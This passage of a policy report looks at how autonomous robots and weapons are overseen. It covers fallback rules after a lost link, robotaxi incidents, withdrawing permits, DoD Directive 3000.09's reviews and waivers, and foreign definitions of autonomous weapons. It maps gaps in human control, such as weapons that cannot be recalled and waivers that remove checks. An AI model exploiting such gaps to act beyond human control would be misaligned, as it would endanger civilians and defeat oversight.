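| Stop | The robot can't make matters worse by going further, and people know where to look for it | It may block a road or stand in danger; an opponent with a jammer can halt it at will |
| Return | The owner gets the robot back, and it retraces a route it has already covered | It needs to know its position, and the route may have changed; an opponent may follow it home |
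| Continue | The robot finishes its job, and short gaps do no harm | A mistake can run on, and the instructions may go out of date |

The ICRC points out that an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so stopping isn't always as cautious as it seems. Continuing suits robots whose owners expect them to be out of contact, such as underwater vehicles and Mars rovers, because people have planned the whole task around it. The case for continuing is weaker the more a robot's permission depends on somebody being available. The supply truck may follow an empty road without a link, but it shouldn't start through the village if its section leader has approved that stretch only with an operator on call.

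The three responses also work in sequence. The truck might drive on for 30 seconds, or about 400 metres at full speed, if trials show that most gaps on its road end by then. It could then go to the nearest lay-by that the section leader marked before the trip and wait there. If contact hasn't returned after 20 minutes, it could go back the way it came, provided its list of approved roads is still valid. The planner should test the sequence from every part of the route to make sure, for instance, that a gap beginning just before the checkpoint doesn't end with the truck parked across the entrance.

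Stopping when the link is lost can be a safe rule for one robotaxi but fail for a fleet, because several hundred taxis stopping in the same minute can close a district. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and says an earthquake could leave hundreds of stopped taxis in the way of rescuers.

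California requires driverless cars to have a redundant communications network, and companies must describe what a car does if the link fails. Redundancy helps only if the two networks don't share a weakness, such as masts that depend on the same substation. A better protection is to make sure a car that loses its link can at least leave the traffic lane by itself.

### Keeping useful records

If nobody was watching, the log may be the only record of what went wrong. California's rules require a driverless car to store sensor data for every automated function from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form nobody can alter, and the company must keep the data for three years. The rules don't specify a recording period after the collision. In the Cruise accident, the car's worst decision came after the first impact, so an owner should keep recording until someone has attended to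 the robot.

Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised, meaning that it stops in a traffic lane and stays there until somebody retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. In the San Francisco power cut, crews had to retrieve 62 or 63 cars. Taken literally, the definition would leave out most of the 1,600 or so other stoppages, in which a car blocked the road for minutes until an assistant answered, then drove itself on.

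The state also no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches off the autonomous mode. Many of these were routine precautions, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) argues that counting them gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. These reports are a reasonable way to judge the driving, but they don't show how much a fleet depends on people.

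To tell whether staffing is adequate before a shortage occurs, an owner needs to log each request for help, with its cause, the wait, the time it took to resolve and the outcome. The owner can use these entries to work out the neglect time, the interaction time and the queue.

### Withdrawing permission

The same records can show that a robot should no longer work alone. The clearest signs are that:

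- it asks for help much more often than it used to
- helpers take longer to answer than the robot can safely wait
- the same failure comes back after a repair
- its software or surroundings have changed since the tests
- its owner can't explain an incident, or withholds part of it

An owner can turn the first of these into a rule. If the patrol robot calls the guard twice a night on average and the calls are independent, six or more calls in one night will happen by chance about once in 60 nights. A guard who goes back to watching the robot after any such night will spend a few evenings a year on false alarms, but will catch a dirty sensor or a bad software update within a day or so. A lack of calls can also be a warning, because a robot that has stopped detecting problems stops calling.

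In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway driving to improve how its cars handled roadworks, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên cao tốc* (2026). The problem recurred on 5 November, when three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a freeway in the San Francisco area. The next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. California's DMV then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

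California's rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore restrict a company's operations before investigating, without the 30 days' notice it normally has to give. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. This makes the company bear the consequences of uncertainty, which seems right when the people at risk are road workers who never agreed to take part.

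The order was also narrow. It rightly kept Waymo's cars out of roadworks despite their excellent average record on injuries, and left them on city streets, where they continue to carry passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the measures the department can now impose. Such limits are useful because a regulator that can only ban a whole service may hesitate too long before acting.

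The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging. Permission to operate robots unwatched depends on the owner's records, and an owner who leaves out the worst part of an incident gives a regulator reason to doubt all the others.

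A company that loses permission to run robots unsupervised should have to show that it has fixed the particular failure before getting permission back. California says it will restore Waymo's freeway permit when the company shows that its cars can detect and avoid construction zones and respond properly to traffic police. Until then, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It will have to keep them attentive through long, uneventful stretches, which Uber failed to do in Tempe.

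## How the United States approves weapons that can act without supervision

A branch of the American armed forces that wants a weapon to choose its own targets usually needs approval from three senior defence officials before formal development starts, and again before troops use the weapon. The rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

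Suppose an army office wants a small drone that flies to a valley, searches it for up to two hours, and dives into any enemy rocket launcher it finds. The office has to work out whether the directive covers the drone, whether the drone qualifies for an exemption and, if it doesn't, what the reviewers must verify.

### Which machines the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not their force is lethal. It clearly includes the drone and would probably include an army patrol robot that drove intruders away with a painful siren.

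The approval policy doesn't cover the supply truck because it excludes unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. The army has to find safety conditions for the truck elsewhere.

The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. If the office instead proposed mining the valley's only road, it would have to satisfy other laws and policies but would not need this review, even though a mine is less discriminating and can't distinguish a rocket launcher from a bus.

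### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, designed so that an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

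The office could build its drone in any of these forms:

| How the drone works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks out a launcher on a screen, and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| The drone picks out launchers while an operator watches and can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed, because the drone hunts targets and doesn't just defend something |
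| The drone picks out launchers with nobody watching | Autonomous | Needed |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of tanks counts, but a model of tank doesn't. Brimstone missiles are therefore semi-autonomous if a pilot aims them at a chosen line of tanks, and autonomous if the pilot sends them to search an area.

A weapon's category can also depend on the procedures its operators follow. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if those procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could be hard to classify in a crowded harbour even if it counts as semi-autonomous over open sea.

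The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, identify them, rank them and time the shot, as long as an operator controls which ones the weapon attacks. If the software proposes 100 launchers as targets in an hour and one operator approves them all, the operator has an average of 36 seconds for each. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. The weapon is still classified as semi-autonomous, although the operator may contribute very little to the decisions.

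*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Covering the whole chain would include the software that now does much of the choosing, but it could also send many ordinary analysis programs to three very busy officials. A narrower remedy would be to require a minimum time for each decision, or evidence that operators reject bad proposals.

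### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon, all of which may aim only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations
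- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

The first exemption is easy to justify because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the weapon that stops it works for a short time in a small area. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar exception for purely defensive weapons. But an air-defence battery guarding a base would probably qualify too, and batteries of that type killed three friendly aircrew in 2003.

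The second exemption is harder to justify because an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to save. If its defensive gun fires on a fishing boat misidentified as an attacker, the navy has risked lives to protect equipment. The operator is supposed to prevent such errors, but that is hard in a fast attack.

An exempt weapon still has to go through testing, a legal review and the ordinary approval process. Procurement guidance must also require officials to record why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

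### The two senior reviews

The launcher-hunting drone isn't exempt, so the office has to submit it for two reviews, and three officials have to approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

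For most weapons, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, so the office can build early prototypes without approval. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, and doesn't include exercises or experiments.

| Subject | What officials must verify before development | What they must verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
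| Operating limits | The weapon completes attacks within the intended time, area and other limits; otherwise it breaks off or asks an operator | Monitoring is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets | Operators can use the weapon with care and within the law of war |
| Testing | Plans exist to test reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed all of these, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
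| Ability to stop | The weapon can end an attack that would exceed its limits | Trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |

Engineers must build the valley and the two hours into the drone as limits. If a launcher drives out of the valley while the drone is following it, the drone has to stop following it or contact its operator. If the drone can do neither, it is better to find out at the first review, because changing a design is cheaper than changing a finished weapon.

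Testing must meet "a sufficient standard" that reflects how much harm an unintended attack could do. The directive gives no figure and leaves the choice to officials, though the under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. By the rule of three, the office would need 300 faultless encounters with civilian trucks to support a claim of at most one wrongful attack in 100, and 3,000 to support a claim of at most one in 1,000.

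US policy requires officials to minimise failure, which it defines as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. Officials don't have to achieve the lowest possible risk, because that would require the weapon never to fire.

After approval, the office needs both reviews again if the drone's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially and the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is sensible, but a lot depends on what counts as substantial. Moving the drone from a desert valley to a forested one should probably count, because the trees may hide both launchers and people.

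### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate." It doesn't require a person to approve each target. For the drone, an officer might exercise that judgment by studying the valley beforehand, confirming that civilians have left, setting the two-hour limit, and launching. That judgment can go out of date before the two hours are up, for instance if a family returns.

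The directive also doesn't clearly require that anyone be able to call the drone back. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let an operator end an attack in time. Other autonomous weapons need procedures for switching functions off, but a procedure that works on the ground may not work once the drone has lost contact. One of the Pentagon's AI principles requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone that shuts down when it detects its own faults might satisfy this principle, but it wouldn't shut down if it mistook a truck for a launcher and detected no fault.

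In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. It is hard for outsiders to find out how often this happens. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on the review process for any particular weapon. So outsiders can read the conditions but can't check how strictly officials apply them.

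### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, citing advances in technology, changes in its own organisation and a changed security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It described the directive's core as unchanged. The two senior reviews and the standard of human judgment did stay broadly the same, but some of the other changes matter.

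According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 definition referred to intervention by a "human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to an operator. The change has little effect because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, which rules out software.

Several additions made the reviews stricter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required attacks to finish within the intended time, and the 2023 version requires them to finish within the intended area too. Reviewers must now also consider risks to people and objects that aren't targets, check that the weapon will be monitored after it is fielded, and confirm that engineers can correct it quickly. A new working group of officials, lawyers and testers advises the reviewers.

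Other changes gave the armed forces more freedom. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is new. The exemption for defending crewed bases and vehicles now extends to networked weapons, which may be some distance from what they protect.

The 2012 directive also had an explicit rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could not, after losing its communications link, attack targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. This may make little practical difference, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review unless it is exempt. But engineers can follow and test an explicit design rule more easily than a requirement they have to infer from a definition.

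The 2023 directive also broadened the waiver. Any one of four officials can now request it, whereas the 2012 directive named three who would request it jointly. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. A separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon. A waiver could therefore remove the senior officials' check that the legal review has happened, but the services would still have to carry out the review.

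### Comparison with the three-part standard

The directive requires evidence of effectiveness, because tests must assess whether the weapon works under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It partly covers comprehensiveness. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and allow for countermeasures, but they don't have to list the situations the task presents or report results for each. A drone that performed well on average could pass even if it did badly in fog, unless a reviewer asked about it.

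Ethically, the directive is strongest on law. Lawyers review the weapon before each approval, and anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the AI principles, people remain responsible for the systems they develop and use. The directive doesn't address the objection that these weapons violate human dignity. Weapons that select people as targets don't qualify for the exemptions for autonomous weapons, but the three officials may still approve them.

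The directive doesn't require proof that an autonomous weapon performs better than an automatic one or one whose targets a person selects. The armed services may support any weapon that is technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards. Ordinary procurement rules also apply and may lead officials to compare alternatives, but approval under the directive doesn't depend on that comparison.

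An invented trial shows why this matters. Testers set out 40 moving launchers and 40 civilian trucks of similar size, and try three weapons:

| Weapon | Launchers hit | Trucks hit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that flies to fixed coordinates (automatic) | 10 | 0 |
| Drone whose operator selects each target (semi-autonomous) | 24 | 0 |
| Drone that selects its own targets (autonomous) | 32 | 2 |

The automatic missile usually arrives after the launchers have moved, and jamming cuts off the operator's drone in some of its attacks. Officials who saw only the last row might accept hitting two civilian trucks in order to hit 32 launchers. If they saw all three rows, they would have to decide whether hitting eight more launchers is worth hitting two civilian trucks, which is much harder to justify. They might also ask whether a jam-resistant radio would let the operator's drone hit most of those eight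 launchers.

Whether a weapon's risk is acceptable depends on what else could do the job. The directive is meant to prevent unintended attacks, so its drafters could reasonably have left the choice between weapons to the people who buy them. But requiring applicants to name the simplest alternative and include its results would take little extra work.

### The orders of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised, without announcement, its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may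 require completely autonomous systems.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without changing the directive, because the directive doesn't require a person in the loop.

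On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to the CSIS analysis. A yearly review is useful for a technology that changes this fast, but the armed forces will need to know whether each new version affects weapons they have already approved.

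The memorandum doesn't specify what the update should say about senior reviews. It does set out general aims, two of which could affect autonomous weapons:

- AI systems must be robust, which the memorandum defines as keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the update adopts this definition, testers will have to take the drone beyond its valley as well as test it inside.
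- No company may be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a weapon in the middle of a battle. It also means that a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the weapon off by itself.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that the memo makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for military AI. The officials who want a weapon may then also judge whether it is ready, which makes independent testers within the Pentagon more important.

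As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there is no sign that the Pentagon has published an updated directive, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Congress may also intervene. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, though its approval doesn't make them law.

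On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

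The new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which creates a gap in the 2023 directive. The directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and submitting autonomous weapons. It treats other combatant commands mainly as users. If the new command is to develop weapons itself, the next version of the directive should give it the same duties.

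### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI oversight on 14 October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covers AI projects in general, including some that identify targets. GAO checked how far the Pentagon had carried out its plan for "responsible AI". Reviews under Directive 3000.09 must confirm that a weapon's AI is consistent with that plan, but GAO didn't examine how officials conduct those reviews.

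GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each in the summer of 2025. It also looked at the Responsible AI Division, the office that helps the rest of the department apply the plan. The main figures appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 of 10 projects |
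| Officials didn't know whether there would be any | 3 of 10 projects |
| Officials had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 projects |
| Officials said none of the project's requirements matched the responsible AI guidelines | 4 of 10 projects |
| Responsible AI Division posts filled in February 2026 | 3 of 10 posts |
| Tasks in the responsible AI plan unfinished in April 2026 | 29 of 64 tasks |

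The three projects without clear monitoring plans are a concern. However, the review's director told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the ten were at an early stage, so there is still time to plan the monitoring. A weapon that needs senior review under the directive should not reach troops without a monitoring regime, unless officials waive the requirement.

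The four projects whose officials had identified no risks may deserve more attention than the other six, because a careful team should find some.

GAO warned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The figures for staff and unfinished tasks, however, cover the whole programme. Three people were in post, one for every 126 reported uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

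The council where different parts of the department discuss responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), GAO thinks it could lapse again unless a charter sets out its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

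### How fast approval should be

Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The war in Ukraine gives his argument some support. Cheap drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, according to The Straits Times, and drone makers can change their designs much faster than a committee can meet. A defence that takes a year to approve may therefore be out of date when it arrives.

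A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how the United States might approve counter-drone weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main measures. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service must accept another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who delay or refuse a request must explain why, and commanders should weigh the danger of waiting alongside the danger of using the weapon. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials can issue an interim approval and complete the paperwork later. Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

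Critics think haste could endanger American troops as well as civilians. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked in a letter how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American forces. He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger such accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident. He also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In September three other senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that the push to adopt AI might be outpacing the Pentagon's governance of it. Anthropic, which supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department partly because the company considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

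Both sides are weighing the same quantities. Let b be the number of lives the weapon would save each day and d the length of the review in days. Let p be the chance that the review would find a dangerous fault that otherwise goes unnoticed, and h the number of people that fault would kill before anyone withdrew the weapon. Waiting for the review saves more lives than it costs if

p × h > b × d

Suppose a gun that shoots down attacking drones would save one life every 50 days at a base, and the review takes 100 days. Two people would die during the review whom the gun would have saved. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard, the review saves 0.6 lives on average, so the base should have the gun now.

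The launcher-hunting drone might also save two lives in 100 days. But a fault in a weapon that searches a valley on its own could kill 30 civilians before anyone grounded it. The review is worth the wait if it has more than about a 7 per cent chance (2/30) of finding such a fault. For a new autonomous weapon that has operated near few real villages, 7 per cent seems a low estimate. The calculation also counts every death equally and leaves out the law, which doesn't allow an army to use an indiscriminate weapon even if it saves soldiers.

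These figures are invented, and officials will rarely know p or h with any accuracy. The formula still helps separate good ways of speeding up approval from bad ones. Accepting another service's test of the same weapon in the same conditions, or filling vacant posts so that applications don't sit in a queue, shortens d and leaves p almost unchanged. Cutting the tests also shortens d, but the fault then stays in the weapon until it kills someone. Interim approval makes the most sense for a defensive gun that an operator can switch off, and much less for a drone that searches for targets with nobody watching.

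## What other armed forces and international negotiations require

The American directive covers the launcher-hunting drone because the drone can select and attack targets once somebody has activated it. Under a definition the British defence ministry published in 2011, neither that drone nor any uncrewed aircraft then in service or development would have counted as autonomous. A government that promises not to build autonomous weapons may therefore be giving up a great deal or almost nothing, depending on its definition.

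### Britain's high bar

The British definition appeared in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, guidance for the armed forces on uncrewed aircraft. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction", perceive its surroundings, and choose between several courses of action without human oversight. It was also expected to understand a situation as well as a person would. A machine that only followed rules, however complicated, was classed as automated.

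By the 2011 standard, the drone is automated because it can recognise launchers but can't understand why its commander wants them destroyed. If a truce began while it was in the air, it would attack anyway. A pilot who heard about the truce would turn back, because the pilot understands what the attack was meant to achieve.

This is a reasonable description of what a machine would need before anyone trusted it with a broad goal in a changing situation, but it is a poor way to decide which weapons need scrutiny, because it can leave weapons outside the rules for being too crude.

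A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence raised a related objection in 2018. It found that the definition, which the ministry had repeated in newer doctrine, differed from those of most other governments. The committee thought this made it harder for Britain to take part in international talks, and asked for a definition closer to other countries'. The ministry said it had no plans to change it. In December 2023, a second Lords committee called for a working definition that didn't depend on any particular technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. The government replied that its approach was already cautious.

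British policy now requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. News' *UK minister* (2023) reports that James Cartlidge, a defence minister, stated this requirement in Parliament in 2023. He said Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them, but he didn't rule out artificial intelligence in weapons.

That phrase doesn't clearly require a person to choose each target. An officer who sets the drone's limits and launches it is involved, and might argue that the context required nothing more. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official said adversaries wouldn't care about keeping a human in the loop. If ministers dropped the requirement,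 they could probably keep their public wording.

After the November talks in Geneva, the minister Luke Pollard again promised human involvement appropriate to the context and human accountability in a parliamentary answer, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The Ministry of Defence is also buying software that helps people choose targets faster. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that 26 companies won places on a four-year programme in January 2026. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. Given the scale of these plans, the ministry should say what human involvement it expects in each context.

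### China's five features

China set an even higher bar in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It proposed that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at least five features:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

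In 2022 China used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and treated others as acceptable if they stayed under human control. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, so its maker can take it out of that class by adding an off switch. Banning the weapons that remain in the class would barely restrict an army, because few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might attack their own side, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

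### A definition based on capability

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

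GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this description if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand, or if its user sends it only against objects.

Before the group adopted its final version in September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, delegates had considered wording based on the designer's purpose or the weapon's main function but had not adopted it. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a drone from the description by calling its autonomous mode a backup.

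In den Bosch also explained that, as in the American directive, a person selects the target if they choose a particular formation, whereas the weapon selects it if they specify only a whole category of targets.

Applied to four weapons, the definitions give very different results:

| Weapon | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 | United States, 2023 | Geneva, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked out | No | No | No | No |
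| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself while the crew can switch it off | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launcher-hunting drone with nobody watching | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imagined machine that grasps its commander's intent and picks its own targets, but obeys an order to stop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Geneva wording may not cover the simplest weapons. A gun that fires at anything warm arguably selects a target without identifying it. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that delegates disputed the word "identify" in 2025. If a state used the word to exclude such guns, the agreement would cover weapons designed to distinguish soldiers from children but omit weapons that fire at both.

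### Dutch advice short of a ban

The Dutch government officially holds that all weapons, including autonomous ones, must remain under meaningful human control. Its defence ministry paid the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research institute, to advise on how the armed forces could use robots responsibly. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019), in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, assume that competition will compel countries to adopt military robots, so they concentrate on how to introduce the robots ethically.

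Most of those robots are for purposes other than using force. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal estimate that 30 per cent of about 500 known military systems were for using force, and that 45 per cent of those were for attack, so offensive weapons made up about 14 per cent of the total.

The paper proposes looking for human control in three places: the robot's life cycle from design to use, its separate functions, and the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The drone's software performs all four steps of the decision cycle over the valley, so someone who looked only there would conclude that nobody is in control. The life cycle also includes the engineers who chose the training pictures, the testers, and the officer who approved the valley. An investigator who looked there would know whom to question, but would still have to decide whether those people had enough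 control.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend considering ethics from the design stage and involving soldiers early enough that they learn to predict the decisions of the robots they will use. They suggest building the core rules of engagement, including humanitarian law, into the software and letting commanders add rules for each mission. They also want the army to tell the public more about where it uses robots.

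The recommendation that the army find functions it can automate without major ethical concerns needs more care. It gives movement, sensing and computer vision as examples, but the supply truck that ran over a person lying in the road failed at those functions. Computer vision raises many more concerns when a truck's brakes depend on it than when it counts crates in a warehouse.

The institute's later report, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021), defines meaningful human control as having at least three elements. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the goal, the weapon and the setting to act lawfully. The weapon has been designed and tested under realistic conditions, and they have been adequately trained to use it.

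An officer could satisfy all three before launch. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that people deploy knowing nobody will be able to stop the attack. By this account, people can meaningfully control an attack they can't call off if they knew enough when they ordered it. That is more plausible for a drone that flies for five minutes than for one that searches for two hours, because the officer's knowledge has less time to go out of date.

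Rademaker and colleagues also list ways robots might improve an army, including speed, reach, accuracy, reliability and cost. But they expected robots to be more likely than people to fail in unforeseen conditions, at least in the short term, and noted that many dispute the claim that uncrewed systems are more precise. An army could use the list to compare the drone with a simpler missile.

### What the Red Cross wants to forbid

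The ICRC wants binding international rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban, which would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and weapons whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase. A person's body sets off both a simple mine and a gun with face recognition.

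The ICRC gives three reasons. First, such weapons would have to recognise civilians as well as wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Second, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, criminals or armed groups might acquire them.

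The first reason is strong because recognizing surrender requires interpreting a person's intent. A soldier with raised hands may be giving up, signalling to a comrade or climbing a wall. If sensors and software improved as Arkin hopes, the risk might fall, and a flat ban would then forbid a weapon that performed better than frightened soldiers. The other two reasons would still apply, since a police state could also use a reliable weapon.

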